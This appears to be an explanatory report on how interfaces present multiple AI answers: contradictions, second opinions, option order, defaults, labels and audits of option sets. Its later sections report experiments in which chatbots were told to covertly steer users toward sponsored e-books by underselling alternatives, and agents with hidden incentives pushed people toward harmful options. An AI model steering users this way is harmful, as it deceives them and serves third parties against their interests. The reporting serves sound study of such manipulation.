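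Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AI models that are correct between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, people who read two passages understood more than people who read one. People who read three understood less, though this gap closed as accuracy neared 100%. The advantage of two passages grew with accuracy, even though a very accurate model rarely contradicts itself. Reading the same information twice in different words may therefore have helped more than seeing contradictions did. Near 98% accuracy, the comparison between one and two passages depends mostly on 18 people who read one correct passage and 18 who read two.

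Lee and colleagues had expected three passages to help, because a third makes it more likely that at least one is right. But people tended to follow the majority. One participant was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". The researchers also suspect that three passages were too much to read closely. A wrong first passage made people less likely to get the main answer right, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

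The comments show both careful and careless responses to conflicting answers. One person wrote that the differing answers "made me think more about what the text was saying". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Fluency is no guide to accuracy here, since the same model wrote both the right and the wrong passages.

The researchers recommend showing one answer if the model is right more than 90% of the time and two if it is less accurate. They argue that a second answer from such an accurate model mainly adds a risk of learning something wrong. This conflicts with their simulated comprehension scores, in which the benefit of two passages was largest for the most accurate models. The experiment used only one question, which is too few to set a cutoff.

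### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested displays of up to ten answers on 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person considered one question while looking at a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences in matching colours. After each display, they rated the effort it took, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. The ratings did not differ significantly between displays.

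A study of 19 people can miss sizeable effects, so this result doesn't contradict the loss of confidence that Lee and colleagues found. The interviews suggest another reason for the result. Participants had different questions, and GPT-4 was consistent on some and contradictory on others.

The ten answers about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn agreed on the main point and differed only in the explanation. This made people more confident. One person said that after getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google."

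The logic puzzle had the opposite effect. It asked which of three unrelated people, Keira, Clarissa or Olive, has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Keira is a firstborn, so her brother must be younger, and Olive's only sibling is a sister. But eight of the ten answers opened by naming Keira, and two of those eight then concluded it was Clarissa. After seeing this mixture, one participant decided that the system "has no idea what it's talking about". This was a fair reading, and a better one than a majority vote, which would have picked Keira. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if a model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, as happened with their own puzzle.

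Two people took variety as a good sign. One thought the extra facts showed that the system was capable, "whether some of the facts are true or not", and the other found the differing answers lifelike. People who asked for advice on work-life balance welcomed variety more, as one would expect when a question has no single right answer. One of them still noticed that some answers recommended strict working hours and others flexible ones.

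### Contradictions inside one answer

Larger experiments have also studied single answers that contradict themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half.

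When a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation, 83% of people agreed with it, compared with 70% when the explanation contradicted itself and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining the answer. Most people accepted the wrong answer even though the numbers that showed it was wrong were in the same paragraph.

The researchers didn't plan these contradictions, which appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. The three questions with contradictions may therefore differ from the other nine in other ways. The pattern suggests that contradictions can be a sign of error, but some may have arisen because the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was right.

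In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately put contradictions in the AI's answers. In August 2025, they gave 604 people a similar set of tasks, in which half of the answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Before the tasks, some participants watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The video didn't change how much people relied on the AI overall, but those who watched the machine version agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers.

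This time, right answers contained contradictions too. For example, one answer correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was banned. The analysis estimated one average drop for right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether the contradictions made people reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

Links to sources worked better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. A link lets people check which side of a conflict is right, which a contradiction alone doesn't do. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

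### Second opinions that always appear

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that tested second opinions with online workers. Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI model's verdict shown beside each review. The model was right on 15. Some participants also saw another person's verdict. The researchers had collected these verdicts in advance from people who never saw the AI's, and grouped those people by whether they agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

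In the first experiment, with 428 people, all three kinds of adviser reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. Advisers who usually agreed with the AI cut overreliance by 12 percentage points and raised underreliance by 6. Advisers who agreed less often had larger effects on both.

The first effect is twice as large as the second, but it applies only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the second opinion improves accuracy only if

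12 × (1 − a) > 6 × a,

which means that the AI must be right less than two thirds of the time. At 75%, the second opinion costs about 1.5 correct decisions in 100. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, which fits a loss this small. They also point out that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely a constant second opinion is to do harm.

The advisers' verdicts show why. There are only two possible verdicts, so rejecting the AI's means choosing the opposite. A disagreement should therefore change someone's mind only if the AI is wrong in more than half of such cases, unless the person has noticed something else in the review. The last column below gives the calculated share of disagreements in which the AI was right.

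| Adviser usually agrees with the AI | Agrees when the AI is right | Agrees when the AI is wrong | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 77% of the time | 82% | 60% | 57% |
| About 50% | 51% | 47% | 73% |
| About 30% | 31% | 27% | 74% |

The AI was usually right in all three rows. When the least agreeable advisers objected, the AI was right 74% of the time, against 75% overall, so their objections gave almost no information about whether it was right. Those objections still lowered people's reliance on the AI the most. People relied on the AI less after a disagreement, whether it was right or wrong, and agreement didn't make them rely on it more.

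The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same verdicts. Telling some participants that these verdicts came from another AI model made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's verdict.

Participants also worked very fast. Each review had 280 to 300 words, and the median participant finished all 20 in 176 seconds, which would mean reading about 2,000 words a minute. At least half of them can't have read the reviews in full. The results therefore describe people who decide quickly from two short verdicts, as someone checking a long queue of routine cases might. Disagreement could help more when people have time to reread the review.

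### Letting people ask

In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants had to click a button to see the second opinion. Lu and colleagues hoped they would do this mainly when the AI seemed wrong. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, and overreliance no longer fell significantly. Most of them never clicked it, so seeing the button may have been enough to make people think the AI needed checking.

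The benefit appears only among people who asked at least once. In the group whose advisers usually agreed with the AI, 31 people asked. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone of similar age, education and programming knowledge from the group without a button. The askers accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their counterparts, and their underreliance didn't rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the group whose advisers usually disagreed with the AI, 44 people asked, and they again showed less overreliance and more underreliance.

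Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for the better result. People asked more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%), and these advisers rarely objected to a right verdict. The first difference is small and only marginally significant, so the advisers probably explain most of the improvement. The comparison is also weak evidence that the button caused the improvement. Even when paired by background, people who choose to ask may differ from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how curious or careful they are.

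The choice of second model therefore matters more than the button. Before adding a second model to an interface, designers can use the coverage test questions to measure how often the first model is right when the two disagree. If it is nearly always right in those cases, the second model will mostly lead people to abandon right answers.

### Making the differences easy to see

People can respond to a conflict only if they find it, and ten similar paragraphs hide a conflict well. Gero and colleagues designed several ways to mark up a set of answers. Their interface keeps the full text of every answer on the screen, because a summary would decide for the user which differences matter. It offers three kinds of highlighting:

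- **Exact matches** shows phrases that recur across the answers.
- **Unique words** shows the words that set one answer apart from the others.
- **Positional diction clustering** finds sentences with similar wording in similar positions and gives them the same colour. If ten drafts all decline an invitation, for example, the ten apologies can share a colour, and the reader can compare those without rereading everything else.

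The answers can appear side by side in a grid. Another layout groups similar sentences from different answers and greys out the repeated words, so that only the differences stand out. This suits the most common kind of difference Lee and colleagues found, in which only the wording changes.

In the main user study, 24 people compared the interface with a plain list. They used 9 to 50 answers to either rewrite an email or work out how models differed. In eight case studies, other people brought their own work, such as writing poetry or examining AI-generated legal advice. The highlighting made comparison easier, and people managed tasks they had thought too difficult. But neither task in the main study required finding a factual error, so easier comparison may not help people judge which answer is true.

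The coloured display in the study by Swoopes and colleagues used the same clustering method and didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported. The researchers suggest that working out what the colours meant may have taken as much effort as the colours saved. People may also have skimmed all the displays, in which case none would feel like much work.

Other designs pick out disagreements about facts. RELIC (2023) is an interactive system that helps people investigate a model's statements by comparing several of its outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the outputs by main answer and showing one passage for each of the two most common answers, labelled with the share of outputs that gave that answer. If ten outputs to the Nobel question split 6, 3 and 1, a user would see one passage labelled 60% and another labelled 30%. Users can then see the disagreement without reading ten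 passages. But on the logic puzzle, this display would have put the wrong answer, Keira, first with a large majority.

### One answer written from several

Some products compare the answers for the user. Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, combines several models' replies. LLM Council, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in November 2025, adds a step in which each model ranks the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A "chairman" model then writes the final answer from the replies and rankings. The user can still open each reply in its own tab.

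Having a model combine the replies has clear advantages. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, many participants found three passages too much, and most of them followed the majority. A model can at least read every reply in full.

The drawback of combining answers is that the user may not see the conflict. Suppose three models answer the Nobel question, two naming Germany and one the United Kingdom. A combined answer could follow the majority and explain Germany's lead with facts about its universities, so the user would see neither the disagreement nor the right answer. Or it could say that Germany and the United Kingdom both have many laureates, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The model that combines the answers may also make the same mistake as the two that named Germany.

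In either case, the result looks like the single passages that nearly everyone accepted, and its explanation makes it more convincing, as consistent explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Tabs with the separate replies partly help, but only if users choose to look at them. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link, and most of Lu and colleagues' participants never asked for a second opinion.

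A combined answer could instead report the split, for example by saying that two models answered Germany and one answered the United Kingdom. People may react differently to that sentence than to reading the separate answers themselves. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which second opinions given without reasons lowered people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The researchers think people need the reasons behind a second opinion to judge it. A combined answer that reports a split should therefore include the minority's reasons and a link to a source that could settle the matter, such as the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates.

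## Ordering the options and marking a recommendation

An interface that keeps the answers separate has to put one of them first. Suppose a coding agent asks which of three databases to use. It might list its preferred option first, preselect it so that pressing Enter accepts it, and label it "recommended". If most people then choose that option, nobody can tell how much its position, the preselection and the label each influenced them.

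### How each influence could work

The order of the options affects which one people pick, because they read from the top and may stop early. Suppose each of three options has a 60% chance of satisfying a given person, and people take the first one that satisfies them. Then 60% of people pick the first option, 24% the second and about 10% the third, even though all three are equally good. People who read everything may still favour the first option, because they assume that whoever made the list put the best one there.

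A preselected option, or default, takes effect unless the person changes it. Changing it takes effort and thought, and some people don't notice that they have a choice. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* that people may also read the default as a recommendation.

Labeling one option "recommended" doesn't make the others take more clicks to choose. The label works only if people trust whoever attached it. It openly shows which option the model prefers, which is useful to someone who is choosing a database, for example, but knows nothing about them. A default hints at the same preference but also makes the other options harder to choose.

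### Search results in a different order

Researchers isolate the effect of position by keeping the content the same and changing only the order. In *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they chose links from Google's result pages. According to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 undergraduates each answered ten questions. Some saw the top two results swapped and others saw all ten reversed, but both groups still clicked the first link most. Pan and colleagues found that the students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. Students given the worse orderings looked more carefully but still did less well.

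Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, 55% in second place and 50% in last place, so moving it down one place reduced its share nearly as much as moving it down nine. Unlike in the original experiment, relevance affected the students' clicks more than position did. They spent 38 seconds on a page with the results reversed, compared with 17 on a normal one.

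Neither study can settle how much position matters compared with relevance. In the replication, only about eight people saw each order, and most participants were studying library science or a related field. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, so they may have given higher ratings to links they had clicked. In the original study, five outsiders rated relevance.

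Order can also affect opinions. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that search rankings favouring one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended this beyond elections to artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. In that study, 1,137 Americans had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine. On each topic, everyone could open the same 30 web pages. Two thirds of the participants saw results that ran from strongly favouring one side to strongly favouring the other, while the rest saw results that alternated between the two sides.

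The number of people who held the favoured view rose by 25% on AI, 31% on fracking and 18% on sexual orientation. These are relative increases, so they are larger than the percentage-point changes. On AI, the share holding the favoured view rose from 50% (124 of 246 people) before searching to 63% (155 people) afterwards.

Epstein is an author of both studies, and the 2024 paper uses data from 2016. The researchers excluded people with strong views, sorted the pages far more one-sidedly than an ordinary search engine would, and measured opinions straight after the search. The shift in opinion might fade, or it might build up. In a follow-up, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, it grew from 14% after one biased search to 23% after three. A set of three short AI answers would probably have a smaller effect than 30 web pages, because more people would read all of them.

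### Browsers in random order

Evidence about short lists comes from choice screens, which ask people to pick a web browser or search engine when they set up a device. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) reports an experiment in which 12,060 people in Germany, Poland and Spain set up a simulated phone or computer. Mozilla makes Firefox, so it has a stake in the subject. About four fifths saw a choice screen, with the best-known browsers shuffled for each person. The shares below come from Mozilla's *Annexes 1 to 3* (2023). The maker's browser is Edge on Windows computers and Samsung Internet on Samsung phones.

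| Share choosing each browser when it was | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Firefox | 23.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| The maker's browser | 16.9% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| Opera | 5.6% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 4.1% |

When Chrome moved from first to fourth position, it lost about a tenth of its share, while the device maker's browser lost more than a third. The browsers appeared in random order, so these differences come from position alone. Position seems to matter less when people already know what they want. Nearly everyone had heard of Chrome, but only 27% had heard of Samsung Internet, whose share on phones fell from 15% to 7.5%. AI answers are more like Samsung Internet, because the user has never seen them before.

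Layout may also matter. Phones showed the browsers in a vertical list, while computers showed them in rows. On computers, Edge's share fell only from 19% to 14%, and position had no reliable effect on Firefox or Opera. This suggests that position matters less when answers appear side by side than when they appear in a column. But the two groups also differed in device and in the browsers offered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

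What people did just before they saw the list affected their choice more than an option's position in it. One group saw the choice screen only after clicking the icon of the maker's browser to open it for the first time. In that group, 19% chose the maker's browser, compared with 11% of those who saw the same screen during set-up. That difference of 8 percentage points is larger than the 6 points the browser gained from being listed first instead of fourth.

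### Preselected options

Making an option the default usually affects choices more than changing its place in the list. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 people and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size means that if half of people choose an option when the alternative is preselected, about 75% choose it when it is preselected. On the same scale, moving a browser from fourth place to first in Mozilla's experiment had an effect of between 0.13 and 0.29.

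Results varied widely around the average. Most studies found that defaults work, but several found no reliable effect and two found the reverse. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and more effect when people took them as advice or as the status quo. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, adds that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early ones.

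One of those early studies, on organ donation, shows why the direction of the default matters. When people had to opt out of donating, 82% chose to donate, compared with 42% when they had to opt in and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Relative to having no default, preselecting the popular choice raised donation by only 3 points, while preselecting the other option lowered it by 37. A designer who wants to know what a default does should therefore compare it with a menu that has no default.

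Mozilla's experiment made the same comparison. Of the people given the device maker's browser without being asked, 49% expected to still be using it six months later, compared with about 10% of those who chose a browser during set-up. These are predictions about an imaginary device, but behaviour in the European Union is consistent with them. EU law has required choice screens for browsers on phones since March 2024. Akesson and colleagues compared 27 EU countries with 43 others and estimated that, from 15 months after the change, daily use of Firefox was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android phones than it would otherwise have been. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. The study covers only Firefox, uses Mozilla's data and has two Mozilla employees among its authors.

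Changing the preselected entry in an agent's menu takes one keypress, which is easier than changing a default browser, so the effort of switching should explain less of its influence. The agent's implied endorsement may explain more, because the person asked the agent for help. The most serious risk is that people press Enter without reading. When an option would be hard to undo, such as deleting files, the agent should preselect nothing.

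### Labels such as "recommended"

The evidence on labels is much thinner. The closest test in Mozilla's experiment added star ratings, numbers of reviews and visible descriptions to the choice screen, along with an extra page explaining what a default browser is. Opera (4.6 stars) gained about 1.3 points, Brave (4.8) gained 0.8 and Chrome (4.0) lost 2.7, but the overall pattern of choices didn't differ reliably from the one without this information. Ratings also come from other users, whereas "recommended" is a claim by whoever built the menu, so people may trust it more or less than they trust ratings.

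Defaults have a stronger effect when people take them as advice. This suggests that an openly labelled recommendation could work too, but we can't tell from it how strong the effect of a label alone would be. It is also hard to know whether a strong effect would be good, because that depends on the quality of the recommended answer. A label that people follow helps them if the recommended answer is right 90% of the time, but if that answer is barely better than the others, the label stops people from looking at the alternatives.

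It makes sense to label an option "recommended" only when the model clearly prefers it, because a menu that always recommends something gives a guess the same label as a near-certainty. It also makes sense to check how often the recommended option turns out to be right. The agent should give its reason in a few words, such as "recommended because your data fits on one computer", so that someone who knows the data will soon triple can overrule it.

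### Ranked, random or grouped

Shuffling the options would give each an equal chance, but it would also discard what the model knows. Suppose that the model's first answer is right 70% of the time and its top three contain the right answer 90% of the time. Suppose too that 40% of people read only the first answer on the screen, while the rest read all three and pick the right one in 85% of the cases where it is there. With the answers ranked, people are right

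0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 90% × 85% = 74% of the time.

If the order is random, the first answer on the screen is right only 30% of the time, and the total falls to 58%. The loss is smaller when the model ranks less well. If its top-ranked answer is right 40% of the time and coverage is still 90%, ranking gives a total of 62%, only 4 points more than a random order.

This calculation assumes that people who read everything choose equally well in either order. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests they don't, since a wrong first passage made people less likely to get the main answer right. That strengthens the case for ranking when the model ranks well, because a good ranking puts a wrong answer first less often. Order also matters in search. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed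 was low on the page, especially when they were looking for a fact.

On contested questions and matters of taste, there may be no best answer to put first, so a random order loses little. Random order spreads the advantage of first place evenly across many users, but each person still sees one position first and may stop there. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that warnings about a biased ranking reduced its effect on voting preferences, but only alternating the results for the two candidates removed it. An AI interface can come close to this by placing the two positions side by side at equal length.

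A grouped layout sorts the options under headings, such as city breaks and hikes. Mozilla used a version of this for its longer lists, with the five most popular browsers at the top and seven others below, each group in random order. Only about 5% of people picked one of the seven. The rest may have ignored those browsers because they were further down or because they were unfamiliar.

| Layout | Main advantage | Main cost | Best suited to |
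|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | People who stop early see the likeliest answer | They also get the model's mistakes | Questions with a right answer and a model that ranks well |
| Random | No option gains overall from its place | The best answer is often low down | Matters of taste, and tests of position |
| Grouped | Readers can skip whole kinds of answer | Someone has to choose the groups and order them | Long lists with several kinds of answer |

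### Measuring a position effect

Clicks on a ranked list can't show how much an option's position affects people's choices. In the email study by Buschek and colleagues, people picked the first of six phrases far more often than the last, but the first was also the one the model rated highest. Separating the effect of position from the effect of the phrase itself requires putting the options in random order, which an example with two options can illustrate.

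Suppose a writing tool shows two drafts to 800 people. The software puts the model's favourite first for a random 400 of them and second for the other 400. In first place, 280 people pick the favourite, which is 70%. In second place, 216 do, which is 54%. The calculation has three parts:

1. **The position effect** is the difference, 70 − 54 = 16 points.
2. **The preference for the favourite** is the average of the two, 62%. People do like it better, but by less than the 70% in a ranked list would suggest.
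3. **The margin of error** is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.54 × 0.46/400), or about 6.6 points. The position effect is therefore probably between 9 and 23 points.

Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,960 people for each order. A company with fewer users can still detect a large effect.

With three or more options, the simplest way to measure the effect of order is to count how often people pick each position. If software shuffles the options and position has no influence, each position should get an equal share. This works even when an AI system writes new options for every request, because shuffling gives each position the same mix of good and bad options over time. In Mozilla's data, averaging each column of the table gives 27% of choices for the first position, 25% for the second, 24% for the third and 22% for the fourth. The rest went to other browsers.

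When the model ranks answers well, shuffling makes the list worse for users, so a designer can shuffle the options on only a small share of requests. Swapping only the top two does less harm, because the most likely answer never falls below second place.

Similar tests work for defaults and labels. Attaching "recommended" to a random option would mislead people, though, so the designer should vary only whether the label appears on the option the model ranks highest. The software can decide randomly and independently whether to put that option first, preselect it and label it, which gives eight versions of the menu. Comparing all the menus that have the label with all those that don't then gives the label's average effect, and the same comparison works for position and preselection.

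## Checking a set of options for hidden steering

Whoever builds a set of options decides which answers users can choose from and how each one reads. The set can therefore steer users even after the options are shuffled and the labels removed.

The simplest way to steer a user's choice is to leave out an option. Suppose a man has £5,000 in savings and owes £5,000 on a credit card that charges 22% a year. He asks his bank's assistant what to do with the savings, and it offers three of the bank's own investment funds. If the best fund earns 6%, he gains £300 a year and goes on paying £1,100 in interest. Paying off the card would leave him £800 a year better off than choosing that fund. Nothing the assistant wrote is false, and he may never find out that it left out the better option.

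A builder can also offer several versions of one idea. A manager asks how to cut costs by a tenth and gets three plans: dismiss staff now, dismiss them over a year, or pay volunteers to leave. All three cut jobs, so comparing them won't show her whether cutting office space would be better. A model with mode collapse can create this illusion of choice without anyone intending it.

An assistant can steer users by describing options unequally, even if it leaves none out. For example, two hotels have the same price, rating and number of noise complaints. The assistant describes one as a beautifully restored townhouse, ideal for an anniversary, and the other as clean, though some guests mention noise. Both descriptions are true, but most couples would probably book the townhouse.

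The last method is to add a decoy, an option that few people pick but that makes another option look better. Suppose a shop sells one six-pack of beer for $1.80, with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another for $2.60, with a rating of 70. The shop then adds a third for $1.80, with a rating of 40. Hardly anyone will buy the third beer, but it makes the first look better because it is clearly worse than the first, while it is still cheaper than the second. It also widens the range of ratings, so the 20-point gap between the original two may look smaller.

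### Do decoys work?

The beer example comes from *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), in which 153 business students made choices of this kind among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the share of the target, the option it was meant to help, by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Most theories of choice assumed that adding an option can never make another one more popular.

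The decoy's effect depended on its position. Decoys that stretched the range on the target's weak point, as the third beer does for quality, added 13 points. Decoys that only filled the gap on its strong point, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added 4 points, which could have been chance.

The effect seems to depend on describing the options in numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, asked 507 people to choose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. For some, they added a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When people saw the chances as numbers, the decoy doubled the share who took the riskier gamble, from 14% to 28%. The share barely changed, from 24% to 26%, when people saw the chances as the shaded part of a wheel.

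Across their experiments, the decoy worked in four of the five that described options only in numbers. It worked in none of the 27 in which people could judge at least one feature for themselves, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photo of a hotel room. In one of these, adding a watered-down grape drink seemed to put people off the normal grape drink, whose share fell from 53% to 39%, although this could have been chance. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 succeeded reliably. Describing options in words or pictures made the effect much smaller.

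In 2014, Huber and his co-authors replied by listing the conditions the effect needs. Trendl and colleagues met all of them in a 2021 study of choices among films and found no effect. Defenders have since suggested that the decoy must also be unmistakably worse than the target but not worse than the rival. The two sides mostly agree that decoys can work on people who compare numbers. Most AI answers are prose, so a decoy among them probably does little. Chatbots also write tables of prices and scores, which are much closer to the beer experiment.

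### Does AI advice protect people from decoys?

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested this in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. They chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online one for $125, and half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. Participants either had no AI help, could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, had to send that chatbot at least one message, or had to message a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

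Without AI, the decoy didn't make the $125 target more popular. Frederick and colleagues had found the same with nearly the same subscriptions. They tried to repeat a classroom test in which the decoy had raised the target's share from 43% to 72%, but among their participants, people at a picnic, the share went from 26% to 23%.

The chatbot made people more susceptible to the decoy. BIT measured this by how far the share choosing the cheap subscription fell when the decoy appeared. It fell by about 10 points among people without AI and by about 30 points, from roughly 85% to 55%, among those who had to message the chatbot. Without AI, the target's share didn't grow, so most of the people who switched must have chosen the decoy itself.

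BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. With two options, the chatbot sometimes wrongly warned that the expensive one was there to make the other look cheap, which pushed people towards the cheap subscription. With three, it correctly identified the decoy but still recommended the target as "the most logical choice" because the target beat the decoy, so identifying a decoy may not stop an assistant from being swayed by it.

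The chatbot did reduce some other biases. When people chose between two meeting rooms, for example, it roughly halved the influence of money already spent, from 29 points to 16. None of this carried over to a later choice made without AI. When everyone chose a gym membership, with or without a decoy, the size of the decoy effect didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The main weakness is that 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to message the chatbot, and those who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the missing people's answers could shrink or reverse the result.

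### Models with instructions to steer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the rest. People used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers told some of the chatbots to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

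| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

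The score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning and labels lowered the share by about 6 points, though this could have been due to chance. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The chatbots steered customers largely by underselling the alternatives. Caveats and lukewarm wording were 55 points more common in descriptions of unsponsored books than of sponsored ones, and descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. Conversations with more underselling were more likely to end with the customer choosing a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, and some customers may have both prompted the tactics and been easier to persuade.

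The steered readers may have lost little. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people in every group kept the book about equally often, between 30% and 39% of the time. After the researchers revealed the steering, that rate fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. But all the books came from lists of readers' favourites, so a random one was likely to be decent, and a sponsor with a bad product would do more damage.

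*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial in which 233 people rated four options in each of several scenarios before and after talking to an AI agent. Agents with hidden incentives shifted participants' preferences towards harmful options. Agents that were also given a set of established manipulation strategies had no greater effect.

These experiments show what models can do when instructed, not that AI companies give such instructions. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to users on its free and cheapest plans, and Google places them above, below and in some countries within its AI Overviews. Anthropic has said that its chatbot, Claude, will carry no ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers. Companies do have a commercial reason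 to make ads hard to tell from answers, though. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which disclosing that a product was an ad made people trust the AI less, even when they had asked for that product.

### Steering that comes from training data

A model can favour some options without being told to. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three models on lists of ten skincare products that were identical except for their names. One name belonged to a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

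This doesn't show that the models' choices were unreasonable. A sensible shopper comparing ten products with identical descriptions might also choose the only name she knew. The preference becomes a problem if it persists when the unknown product is better. A new company would then struggle to get onto the list, and users might never learn that it existed.

Switching to another model may not remove the steering. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that different models prefer similar brands and cultures whatever the user's persona or question, and that they often favour American ones more than their position in the world market warrants.

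The remedy depends on the cause. A company can quickly delete an instruction, but correcting a preference that came from training data requires retraining the model or adding lesser-known options after generation. Running the same requests without the company's instructions helps identify the cause. If the preference disappears, the instructions caused it. Otherwise, it came from training or from web pages the model consulted, whose owners may have written them to attract recommendations. This test can't show whether the company intended the preference, since it could also have trained the preference into the model on purpose.

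### Every set leaves something out

The best defence of designers is that users want the assistant to narrow their options. A reader who asks for an e-book can't look through 5,495 of them and wants nearly all of them left out. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) points out that buyers have always considered only a few of the available brands, and that an AI answer has limited room. There is also no neutral rule for choosing or presenting the options. A random draw favours whatever the catalogue has most of, and descriptions of equal length flatter an option with little to recommend it. If every set steers users, then calling a particular set steered doesn't distinguish it from any other.

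Some rules for choosing options serve the user's request and others serve someone else, and a builder can state the rule and let people test it. "The three best-reviewed hotels under £150" leaves out hundreds of hotels, but few people would object to that. A bank customer would object if he learned that his bank's assistant considered only the bank's own funds. Disclosure has to say what the set leaves out, and even then it may not be enough, since more than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels still took a sponsored book. Testing is useful here because it doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

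### How to audit a set

Suppose a travel assistant shows three hotels for each request, and some hotels pay the company a commission.

1. **Write down the rule.** State what the three hotels are supposed to be, such as the best matches for the user's dates, budget and purpose.
2. **Generate a larger pool.** Collect about 30 candidates per request from several sources, including a plain database search and a run without the company's instructions. A pool from the assistant alone would share its blind spots.
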